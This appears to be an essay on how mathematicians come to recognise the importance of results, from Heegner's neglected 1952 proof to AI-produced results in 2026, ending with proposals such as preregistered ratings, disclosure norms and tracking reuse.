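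In 1952 Heegner published a proof that there is no tenth imaginary quadratic field with class number one. According to Patterson's *The life of Kurt Heegner*, he never held a university post. His argument relied on Heinrich Weber's textbook on modular functions, which had been out of fashion as a subject for half a century. Birch (2004) writes in *Heegner Points* that by 1952 nobody was left who knew the book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. The paper's "amateurish and rather mystical style" did not encourage anyone to try to follow it.

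Most mathematicians came to believe that Heegner's proof had a gap, although *Alan Baker* (2020) notes that some circles had accepted it. Stark (2007), in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, recalls finding the paper as a doctoral student in 1963, the same year people at a conference repeated that it was wrong. The usual complaint was that Heegner had relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's, but he had used it only in other parts of the paper. Alan Baker and Harold Stark each published a solution to the class number problem in 1966–67, and others then went back to Heegner's. Bryan Birch had to read Weber's book first, but by the end of 1967 he had established that Heegner, who had died in 1965, was right.

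The more important part of Heegner's paper was about which whole numbers are the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. For example, the triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6 has area 5. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves a remainder of 5 or 7 when divided by 8 is the area of such a triangle. Birch writes that this part was clearly correct, but that nobody realised it contained the beginnings of a valuable new method.

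The method finds solutions in fractions to the equations of elliptic curves. Heegner's version worked only for certain special curves, and Birch took until about 1973 to simplify and generalise it. The generalised version shows that a very broad class of elliptic curves has a natural supply of special points, now called Heegner points. Birch lectured about them in Rome, Paris, Kyoto and Moscow, and at Harvard, but got very little immediate response.

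Interest in Heegner's construction grew after 1982, when Benedict Gross and Don Zagier proved a formula that shows when it gives a non-trivial solution. Their work also helped to solve the class number problem for every class number, not only 1, a solution Goldfeld dates to 1985. Darmon, in *Heegner points, Stark-Heegner points, and values of L-series*, calls Heegner points the key to the most decisive progress on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2026, *CM fibers of Shimura parametrizations and thirteen proofs of the class number* used the Gross–Zagier theorem to give new proofs of the result Heegner published in 1952.

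Mathematicians took about 15 years to accept Heegner's proof, and about 15 more to see the value of his method. If a proof checker like Lean had existed in 1952, it could have removed the first delay but not the second.

### A result recognised within days

Some results win recognition almost immediately. In August 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, announced a new way to test whether a number is prime. Their method, published in *PRIMES is in P* (2004), always gives the right answer, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. Unlike Miller's 1976 test, it did not depend on an unproved hypothesis.

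Bornemann (2003) reports, in an article also titled *PRIMES Is in P*, that experts were convinced after only a few days. The computer scientist Shafi Goldwasser called the discovery "the best result I've heard in over ten years". By the end of the week, Dan Bernstein had posted a one-page proof of the main result.

None of the obstacles that Ruffini and Heegner faced applied here. Specialists already agreed that the question was important, and the proof was short enough for many of them to read right away. The acclaim was for settling a famous question, so experts could recognise the achievement without waiting for anyone to use it. The immediate practical benefit was modest. Robinson (2002), in *New Method Said to Solve Key Problem in Math*, pointed out that existing tests were already fast and had only a small chance of giving a wrong answer or none.

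### Measuring late recognition

We cannot tell from a few histories how common late recognition is. Researchers who study citations call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it is hardly cited for years and then cited heavily. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million natural and social science papers published between 1900 and 2011 for sleeping beauties. Earlier studies had chosen a minimum length of sleep and a minimum number of citations, so their counts depended on those choices. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score, the beauty coefficient B.

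To calculate B, we draw a straight line from the number of citations in the year of publication to the number in the paper's best year. For each year up to the best one, we work out how far the paper fell short of the line and divide by its citations that year, or by 1 if it had none. B is the total:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for t = 0 to m.

Here cₜ is the number of citations t years after publication, m is the year with the most citations, and ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀)t/m is the height of the line in year t. The table shows an invented paper that is cited most in its fifth year.

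| Years after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Shortfall divided by citations (or by 1) | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The last row adds up to 19, so B = 19. The paper "awakens" in the year when it is furthest below the line, which is year 4. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0. If a paper has no citations until its best year, the formula simplifies to B = cₘ(m − 1)/2. With 20 citations in year 50 and none before, B would be 490.

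The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 chemistry paper that began to attract many citations in 2002. Ke and colleagues found that scores ranged continuously from ordinary papers to sleeping beauties, and concluded that the phenomenon is "not exceptional". But only about one paper in a thousand scored above 90, the score of a paper with no citations in its first ten years and 20 in its eleventh.

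Some papers may gain recognition late by chance. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulated scientists who choose their citations at random, and one simulated paper went almost unnoticed for ten years before becoming popular. Ke and colleagues tried two other simple models on physics papers. When they shuffled the citations at random, the highest score for delayed recognition was 30, compared with 1,722 in the real data. A model in which new papers tend to cite those that already have many citations also failed to produce such extreme cases. Chance may therefore explain many mild cases, but these models do not explain the most extreme ones.

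Of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, the most extreme cases, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. This fits the idea that a result's importance may depend on a use that does not exist when the result appears.

There is less evidence about mathematics. Citations to the ten highest-scoring mathematics papers began to rise sharply between 37 and 105 years after publication, with a median of about 80. Norbert Wiener's 1938 paper on random processes scored highest, and its rise began in 2001. Jean Leray's 1934 paper on viscous fluids, a founding work on the Navier–Stokes equations, scored second highest, and its rise began in 1995.

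But a late surge in citations does not always mean late recognition. By this measure, the surge for Johan Jensen's 1906 paper on an inequality began in 2006, although the inequality had been in textbooks for decades. Mathematicians often use a well-known result without citing the original paper, and there are far more citing papers now than in 1950. Mathematics also supplied a large share of the top 0.1% of papers across all fields, but a field's share depends partly on its size. The figures do not show what proportion of important mathematical results were recognized late.

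### Why the famous cases can mislead

We know about Ruffini and Heegner because other people eventually recognised their work. Such examples leave out good results that everyone forgot and results that experts praised at first but nobody went on to use. Most neglected papers never become famous, so obscurity is no sign of hidden value. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites an earlier finding that, for papers with almost no citations, the chance of later attracting attention falls steeply the longer they go unnoticed.

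Measuring how often first judgements are wrong would require recording them for many results and checking each one decades later. Epoch AI's advance ratings could eventually allow a small test of this kind.

Hindsight makes the historical cases harder to judge fairly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them an ending, which differed between groups, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. People tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely, even when they tried to ignore it.

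Mathematicians can make the same mistake about earlier work. Stark writes that two papers Edmund Landau published in 1918 contained "all the ingredients" for a theorem that Carl Ludwig Siegel proved in 1935. That may be so, but those ingredients were much harder to pick out before anyone knew how the proof went. Birch, who understood Heegner's method better than almost anyone in the early 1970s, writes that "with hindsight" he should have realised it was worth developing for its own sake. If he missed this after years of work on the method, we can hardly blame readers in 1952 for missing it too.

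Later use is also an imperfect measure of importance, because people can use only what they have noticed. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of how a small social group split in two. Few people cited it for about 30 years. Then an influential 2002 paper used Zachary's data to test a method for finding communities in networks, and other researchers adopted the same example. The study became important as a convenient test case, and another small network might have served just as well. A famous author does not guarantee attention either. A 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein and two colleagues is among the top "sleeping beauties", papers that are rarely cited for years and then cited often.

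Klowden and Tao suggest that mathematics used to grow slowly enough for mathematicians to correct their judgements of importance over time. They expect that mathematicians will need to make these judgements much more deliberately if AI mass-produces results.

### What is visible from the start

The number theorist G. H. Hardy thought that mathematicians could recognise some importance without waiting. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), he called a theorem serious if it connects significant mathematical ideas, and he looked for generality and depth in those ideas. A general idea is used in many areas of mathematics and in the proofs of many kinds of theorem. Depth is harder to define. Hardy pictured ideas in layers, with the deeper ones usually more difficult, and placed irrational numbers in a deeper layer than whole numbers.

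Hardy's example of a fact that lacks these qualities is that, apart from trivial cases, 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089) are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals. The fact is correct and mildly surprising, but neither the statement nor its proof leads to further mathematics. Hardy counts Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes as serious. Most mathematicians would agree with both judgments without checking citations.

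The historical cases partly support Hardy. Mathematicians had been looking for a formula for fifth-degree equations for more than 200 years when Ruffini wrote his book, and Gauss's class number problem was 151 years old when Heegner solved it. Mathematicians already knew that an answer to either would matter, but they needed more time to accept the proofs and to find out what else the methods could do.

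Practical uses were harder to foresee, even for Hardy. He wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory and that nobody was likely to for many years. Less than 40 years later, prime numbers had become the basis of a widely used method of encryption. His test of generality also depends partly on proofs that other mathematicians have yet to find.

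## How have AI results looked after longer scrutiny?

In 1996 a computer program proved a conjecture that several good mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so for at least one machine result we can compare early judgments with how it looks thirty years later. Most of the other results are much more recent, and the most impressive date from 2026.

### The Robbins conjecture

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to derive all its laws. If x + y means "x or y" and n(x) means "not x", two of the equations state that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. The third is

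n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins conjectured soon afterwards that a simpler equation could replace it:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

This equation is true in ordinary logic. If "x or y" and "x or not y" both hold, then x holds. The hard part was showing that all the other laws follow from it and the first two equations. Robbins and Huntington failed to show this, and the logician Alfred Tarski later worked on the problem with his students.

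*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) describes a proof to which both people and programs contributed. In the early 1980s Steve Winker proved by hand, using ideas from computer searches, that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it has two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). On 10 October 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved that such elements always exist, after searching for about eight days.

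EQP derived new equations by matching parts of old ones, and the number of possible matches grows very fast. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example in which x + x + x can match y + z + u + v in 1,044,569 ways. A rule that McCune built into the program cut these to 139.

Larry Wos told the New York Times that December, "It's a sign of power, of reasoning power" (Obermiller, 1997). Wos was hardly neutral, having worked on automated reasoning since the 1960s at Argonne National Laboratory, where McCune wrote EQP. A mailing-list post from the same month, *breakthrough in AI*, was more measured. Its author wrote that the conjecture was not a toy problem, but was on the fringe between mathematics and logic.

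The Robbins proof has held up. McCune used a second program to reconstruct it in full detail and a third, very simple program to check every step. He published simpler proofs in 1997. But the proof led to little new mathematics. In *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, Argonne National Laboratory listed only a few theoretical applications, to the size of sets of axioms, and said it knew of no practical ones. By 2004 Hurd was describing the proof as the first time a computer had found a checkable proof of a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

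After thirty years, "reasoning power" seems too generous a description of EQP if it meant more than the ability to carry out logical deductions. EQP handled only equations, people had supplied its strategies, and most open problems could not even be stated in its language. Wos also predicted that automated reasoning would soon deliver far more than artificial intelligence because automated reasoning did not try to imitate the human mind, but the results of 2026 came from neural networks trained on human writing. McCune's precaution of having a small, separate program check the proof has held up much better, and Lean's kernel now does the same job.

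### Matrix multiplication, 2022 to 2025

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. The usual method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications of numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum but found a method that uses seven.

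Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. Each time the size doubles, Strassen's method needs seven times as many multiplications instead of eight, so the total for two n×n matrices grows like n^2.81 instead of n³. The smallest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries to write down. In August 2026, *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still gave 2 as the conjectured value.

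In October 2022 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, which treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game. Each move was one multiplication, and the goal was to finish in as few moves as possible. Its best-known method multiplies 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, while Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 49, but AlphaTensor's method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. DeepMind presented AlphaTensor as the first AI system to discover new algorithms for such a basic task. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from another of AlphaTensor's solutions, for 5×5 matrices, and reduced the number of multiplications from 96 to 95. This built on AlphaTensor's result, but only to set a slightly better record of the same kind.

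AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and an automatic test to keep the improvements. It found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. DeepMind called this the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting for 56 years. Critics soon pointed to older methods by Shmuel Winograd and Abraham Waksman, from 1968 and 1970, which take 48 and 46. Winograd's uses the identity

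x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be reused for several entries. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries needs two new products, or 32 in all. The rows and the columns add 8 each, for a total of 48.

Winograd's identity holds only if x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but not always of matrices. His method, unlike AlphaEvolve's, therefore doesn't work on a large matrix cut into blocks, which are themselves matrices. AlphaEvolve's record was genuine, but narrower than it sounded to anyone who thought that no method before 2025 used only 48 multiplications. A month after AlphaEvolve's result, three researchers in France published a version that does not need complex numbers.

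Neither record could have lowered the best known exponent, which was already about 2.37. Applied repeatedly to blocks, a method with 47 multiplications for 4×4 matrices gives an exponent of log 47 / log 4, or about 2.78, and one with 48 gives about 2.79. Mathematicians had reached 2.37 with a different approach, the laser method, which saves work only for enormous matrices.

AlphaEvolve did help lower the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent in August 2026, from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The last step of the laser method is an optimisation problem, which Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues enlarged from about 25,000 adjustable numbers to 7 million in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). Their own optimisation algorithm accounted for about 60% of the small improvement in the bound, and AlphaEvolve's refinements of that algorithm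 accounted for the rest.

### The exponent is exactly 9/4

That record lasted about two months. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof starts from an efficient way to multiply polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with ten coefficients each takes 100 multiplications if done term by term, but 19 are enough, because the product is determined by its values at 19 points.

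Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, turned OpenAI's argument into an explicit algorithm. Suppose we want to multiply one polynomial A by many others, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Pass multiplies A by combinations such as P₁ − zP₂ and P₂ − zP₃, where z is the variable. When he shifts the results and adds them up, the terms in the middle cancel, which leaves a gap with room for part of one more product. In this way, c multiplications of slightly longer polynomials yield c + 2 useful results. Repeating the trick in many variables gives any exponent above

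(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, which is better than the August record. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the limit is 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The algorithm has no practical use, since it would beat existing ones only on absurdly large matrices.

Experts responded quickly and favorably to OpenAI's proof. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) credited it with "new ideas" in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, which presented a more general version on 22 October. They disclosed that they had used language models to understand the proof. By 9 November, explanations or simpler versions had followed in Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026), in work by Pass, and in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026).

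There is little sign that AlphaTensor or AlphaEvolve contributed to this proof, which relies mainly on polynomial multiplication and a theory that Strassen published in the 1980s. Amanov and colleagues cite neither system, and Pass mentions the August result only as an earlier record. The earlier work may have been in the training data for OpenAI's model, but the proof doesn't depend on it. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (October 2026) cites the August result, so that result had at least some influence within its own tradition.

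Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of OpenAI's ingredients could give an exponent below 9/4. That left open whether other ingredients might do better. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that none can. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof works by contradiction. Anyone with a faster algorithm could use it to keep shrinking a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a minimum that OpenAI's model had proved separately.

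Maier and others treated the value 9/4 as the news, especially since many researchers had expected 2. The next day, Or Zamir, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, noticed that an intermediate step answers a question from the early 1970s, according to WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag uit de jaren* (2026). The question concerns circuits of logic gates, each of which turns one or two bits into one new bit. Computer scientists suspected that the number of gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the length of the input, but they couldn't prove it for this or any similar problem. The step in OpenAI's proof implies that the number does grow faster, though perhaps only slightly.

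Daniel Weis wrote out the derivation that same day and checked it in Lean. Go Check Yourself, a group of outside checkers, reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026, updated 5 December) that it had rebuilt OpenAI's own formal proof and passed it through two independent programs.

OpenAI had not drawn attention to the result about circuits, and Zamir didn't know whether anyone there had seen its significance. He found the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated", according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. Bounds on circuits matter because a strong enough one would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The new bound is nowhere near strong enough, but Zamir suggested, as an illustration, that if the chance of mathematicians ever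 settling the question had been 1%, it might now be 5%.

Between 24 and 25 November, someone who cared about circuits read the proof, which had not changed. Similarly, Alpöge, who was thinking about the Riemann hypothesis, had read OpenAI's October release.

### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's announcement of 20 May (OpenAI, 2026) quotes a textbook that calls this possibly the best-known problem in its field. A square grid can produce many unit-distance pairs. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point deep inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid turns that distance into 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks towards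 zero as n grows.

OpenAI's model found arrangements that exceed this limit. The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these numbers with elements of much larger number systems, which offer more ways for two points to be one unit apart. Class field theory, a part of algebraic number theory that describes how such systems extend one another, guarantees that suitable systems exist.

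The first reactions were very favourable. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the Annals of Mathematics. The number theorist Arul Shankar said that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas", according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Both comments appeared in material that OpenAI published with the result, so the company had chosen whom to ask. But journalists soon agreed. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that would probably have been accepted by the top journal. By 8 June, *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) treated its correctness as settled and turned to worries about credit and checking.

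People improved the result substantially within weeks, Quanta Magazine reports. About a week after the announcement, mathematicians had also adapted its main technique to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The conjecture was that adding and multiplying pairs from a large set cannot give both few different sums and few different products. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 different sums but 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums but 7 products. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, found sets of real numbers with fewer of both than the conjecture allows. The version for whole numbers remains open.

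This is the best early evidence of lasting value in any of the 2026 cases, because people other than the technique's inventor used it to solve a different problem. Doubts about how surprising the idea was, like those in the essay on Bruce Schneier's website, may lower our estimate of the model's originality, but they don't make the technique less useful.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as in {6, 10, 15}. In Problem 1196, each number a in such a set has the weight 1/(a ln a), and the question is whether the weights must add up to at most slightly more than 1 when all the numbers are large. Mathematicians had worked on it for about 60 years. GPT-5.4 Pro answered yes in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

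The model used a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position. This one moves through the whole numbers, and of any two numbers it visits, one divides the other. No member of a primitive set divides another, so the walk can visit at most one of them, and the chances of visiting each member add up to at most 1. The key step is designing the walk so that its chance of visiting a given number a is very close to 1/(a ln a).

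Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician and expert on primitive sets, called the argument a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. Tao noted that it revealed a previously undescribed link between Markov processes and what he calls the anatomy of integers, the study of how whole numbers are built from their factors. He wrote that this "would be a meaningful contribution" well beyond the one problem.

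Tao wrote "would be", so his judgment is partly a forecast. In May 2026 he, Lichtman, Price, Barreto and others published a joint paper on the problem, so specialists thought the idea was worth developing. Stronger evidence that the link matters would come if someone else used Markov chains to answer a question that nobody had connected with problem 1196.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map in three dimensions sends each point (x, y, z) to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume near each point. If the determinant is a constant other than zero, the map is reversible close to every point. The conjecture was that such a map must also be reversible as a whole.

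Other functions can be reversible locally but not overall. The slope of the exponential function e^z, for instance, is not zero for any complex z, but the function equals 1 at both 0 and 2πi. Mathematicians hoped that polynomials were too rigid to behave like this. The counterexample that Alpöge presented in July is a polynomial map that has a constant determinant but sends different points to the same place. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives counterexamples in every higher dimension, but not in dimension two.

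People could check immediately that the counterexample was correct. Weinreich (2026) notes in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that anyone can verify it by hand, but that it is much harder to see where it came from. Tao soon explained on his blog how he had "digested" it, and disclosed that much of the explanation came from AI.

Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, regards this as a warning. He compares mathematicians who pass on AI explanations of AI results to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other. The novice cannot lose both games but understands neither. Weinreich argues that these mathematicians become messengers, because people understand best what they have written themselves.

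This is a fair worry about how mathematicians learn, but an explanation can be good whoever wrote it. Students routinely come to understand proofs from textbooks they didn't write. A better test is whether readers of Tao's account can now construct other counterexamples or tell which maps will fail. Weinreich reports that tens of sequel papers appeared within a week, many of them written with AI. That is evidence of interest, but we would have to read the papers to know how many contain an idea that explains the original map.

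### How the verdicts have changed

| Result | First verdict | Later verdict | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | A sign of "reasoning power" | Correct and a historical first, but with few uses | 30 years |
| AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications, 2022 | AI can discover new basic algorithms | Correct, but no visible part in the 9/4 proof | 4 years |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications, 2025 | First improvement on Strassen in 56 years | Correct for blocks, but older methods do as well for ordinary numbers | Days to weeks |
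| Exponent at most 9/4, October 2026 | A breakthrough with new ideas | Simplified by several people, then proved to be the best possible | 7 weeks |
| Exponent exactly 9/4, November 2026 | An unexpected answer to a central question | Also answers a question about circuits from the 1970s | 1 day |
| Unit distance conjecture, May 2026 | Good enough for the top journal | Improved by people, and its technique disproved another conjecture | 1 to 11 weeks |
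| Erdős problem 1196, spring 2026 | A "Book Proof" with a possible new link | Developed in a joint paper, with its wider value still open | Weeks |
| Jacobian conjecture, July 2026 | Correct, but of unclear origin | Partly explained, with many sequels of unknown value | 1 to 2 weeks |

Nobody has overturned any of these results, but people have revised their views of how valuable they are. They now think less of the Robbins proof and AlphaEvolve's method, and Epoch AI has lowered its rating of the Ramsey hypergraph problem. They think more of the unit distance disproof and the 9/4 proof, because they found uses for them that the announcements had not mentioned. It is too early to tell whether assessments of the results on problem 1196 and the Jacobian conjecture will change.

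It is too early to compare newer AI results fairly with older ones. The newer ones may hold up better, since people have reused ideas from the 2026 proofs, whereas EQP's proof of the Robbins theorem contained very few such ideas. But the 2026 proofs have been out for only a few weeks, which is long enough for someone to find a quick application and far too short for interest in a result to fade. After thirty years we can see that the Robbins theorem led to little further work, but nobody could have known that in January 1997.

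Like the historical cases, this list is skewed toward famous results. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry in October 2026 after someone found a sign error. None of the three had a formal proof. Such reversals get much less attention than the solution of a conjecture from 1946, so a list of well-known results will nearly always leave them out.

Some of the judgments revised most quickly were about what AI could not do. After OpenAI's August results, The Decoder wrote that AI was no closer than people to solving the remaining Millennium Prize problems. AI systems then resolved Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

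## What can be judged soon after a result appears?

Some of the information needed to judge a result exists on the day the result appears but is unwritten or private. For example, a company may know how many of its attempts failed, and a specialist may have a view of how important the problem was before anyone solved it. Several proposals would make such information public early, and others try to estimate what mathematicians will later think of a result.

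### Writing judgements down in advance

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect any data, so that they can't adjust them to fit the results. Epoch AI's advance ratings apply this idea to the importance of problems. When it released its first collection in January 2026, Epoch AI also listed five things that would make it cautious about an AI solution:

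- **Collaboration.** People may have supplied the main ideas.
- **Prior art.** An existing result may already have done most of the work without the specialists knowing. Adapting known results in a new way needs no caveat, because much of mathematics is like this.
- **Conventional computing.** A huge search may have replaced mathematical insight.
- **A faulty verifier.** The program may accept an answer that lacks the conceptual advance the contributor wanted.
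- **Sample bias.** AI may be unusually good at the kind of problem that a program can check.

The ratings help readers judge importance, and the caveats help mainly with novelty and understanding. The caveat about collaboration was useful in August, when Epoch had to decide how to label the polynomial for M₂₃. Epoch had already announced that it would consider who was responsible for the conceptual part, so nobody could fairly accuse it of inventing the requirement to deny AI the credit. But none of the five caveats covers Epoch's reason for removing the hypergraph problem, which was that the problem had never been notable enough.

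Vague caveats could also excuse almost any outcome. For instance, Epoch set no threshold for how much of the conceptual work an AI must do. A company could also try every problem and announce only its successes. Epoch requires anyone who buys access to its verifiers to report any success to Epoch and the problem's contributor, but that condition doesn't cover failures.

### Disclosing the work behind a result

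In June 2026 a working group that formed after a conference in Leiden published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The group asks authors to describe their tools and computing resources in every paper, to cite earlier results precisely, and to admit when they cannot trace an idea's source. It also warns that companies often announce results in press releases or blog posts without the information others need to evaluate them. But it doesn't specifically ask for prompts or the number of failed attempts.

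*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, proposes a fuller record that would include the exact model and tools, the resources used, every human intervention and the history of reviews. It also points out that outsiders can reproduce a result by rechecking the formal proof, rerunning the process that found it, or reconstructing the argument themselves. Anyone with a suitable computer can recheck OpenAI's formal proof for Navier–Stokes, but only OpenAI can rerun the search, because the proof came from internal models that nobody outside the company can use. Baker complains about this lack of access in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*.

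Disclosure helps most in judging novelty and understanding. Xie could spot an uncited source for one of OpenAI's October results only because OpenAI had released a summary of the model's reasoning. Disclosing the number of attempts would also help distinguish a system that usually solves such problems from one that got lucky once.

The main weakness is that outsiders can seldom check whether a disclosure is complete. A company could leave out failed attempts by calling them preliminary tests. One remedy would be to register each attempt before it starts, as medical researchers register clinical trials.

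Authors also need a reason to be frank about AI's role, since the M₂₃ team lost the AI label by describing its collaboration honestly. Baker, who sits on several editorial boards, sees a consensus emerging that journals should judge the mathematics and not how much of it came from AI. Such a policy would remove one motive for hiding AI's role, but hiring and prize committees would still have to work out who deserves credit.

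### Could the authors give a talk on it?

Tao suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that properly credits earlier work. The rule tests whether people have understood the proof, and the requirement to credit earlier work also helps in judging whether the result is new.

A talk can reveal things about a proof that a paper doesn't. Tao notes that in papers written by people, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the difficulty lies. AI can polish a proof until the routine steps and the hard ones look equally easy. A speaker has to choose which steps to spend time on, and specialists can interrupt to ask why an assumption is necessary. Universities have long examined doctoral students in a similar way.

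The rule would have kept the Riemann proof from being published in November, because Alpöge had not mastered much of the mathematics in it. Tao goes further and would treat a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. His view is fair as a comment on people's understanding, but the Lean files still contained a proof of the hypothesis.

Withholding those files would also have delayed useful work. Within ten days of their release, other people working with AI had produced a much shorter proof and extended the method to new number systems. A milder rule would let authors release a formal proof at once but make journals wait until somebody can give the talk. This would keep most of the benefit of Tao's proposal without slowing down the people best placed to explain the proof.

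Authors could try to pass by memorising an AI-written script, so the questions would matter more than the talk. A journal could choose the questioners and keep their questions secret. Even then, a good talk would show only that the speaker understood the proof, and the AI's understanding would need a separate test.

### Tracking reuse

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, propose using citations to track how often people use a concept that AI discovered. This measures importance more directly than the other proposals, but it takes time. Lean's library could make the counts more exact, because its files show which earlier theorems each proof uses.

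Where people use an idea may matter more than how often they use it. In a comment on Peter Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, the mathematician Peter Shor calls a connection with another area of mathematics "almost the only sure sign" that a line of research was worthwhile. He adds that some worthwhile research never leads to such a connection, so the lack of one is only weak evidence against a line of research.

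Barkeshli and colleagues also discuss a formula that gives an estimate immediately. It measures how much a new definition or lemma, A, would shorten an existing body of work, P:

U(A) = cost(P) − cost(A) − cost(P rewritten using A).

We can roughly measure a lemma's value by the number of lines it saves. Suppose 20 proofs all contain the same ten-line argument, which takes up 200 lines in total. If we state the argument once as a 12-line lemma and cite it in one line per proof, we need only 32 lines, so the lemma saves 168 lines.

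Anyone could calculate this on the day a result appears, but the formula measures only how much a lemma simplifies existing mathematics. Heegner's method would have scored very low in 1952, because nobody had yet written the proofs that would use it.

Counts of reuse are also easy to inflate now that AI can write papers quickly. Some of the many sequels to the Jacobian counterexample, for example, may only change its details. A stricter count would include only independent teams that used the idea to solve a problem posed before the result appeared. The technique from the unit distance disproof would meet this standard, since mathematicians outside OpenAI used it to disprove an older conjecture of Erdős's.

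### Testing on the past

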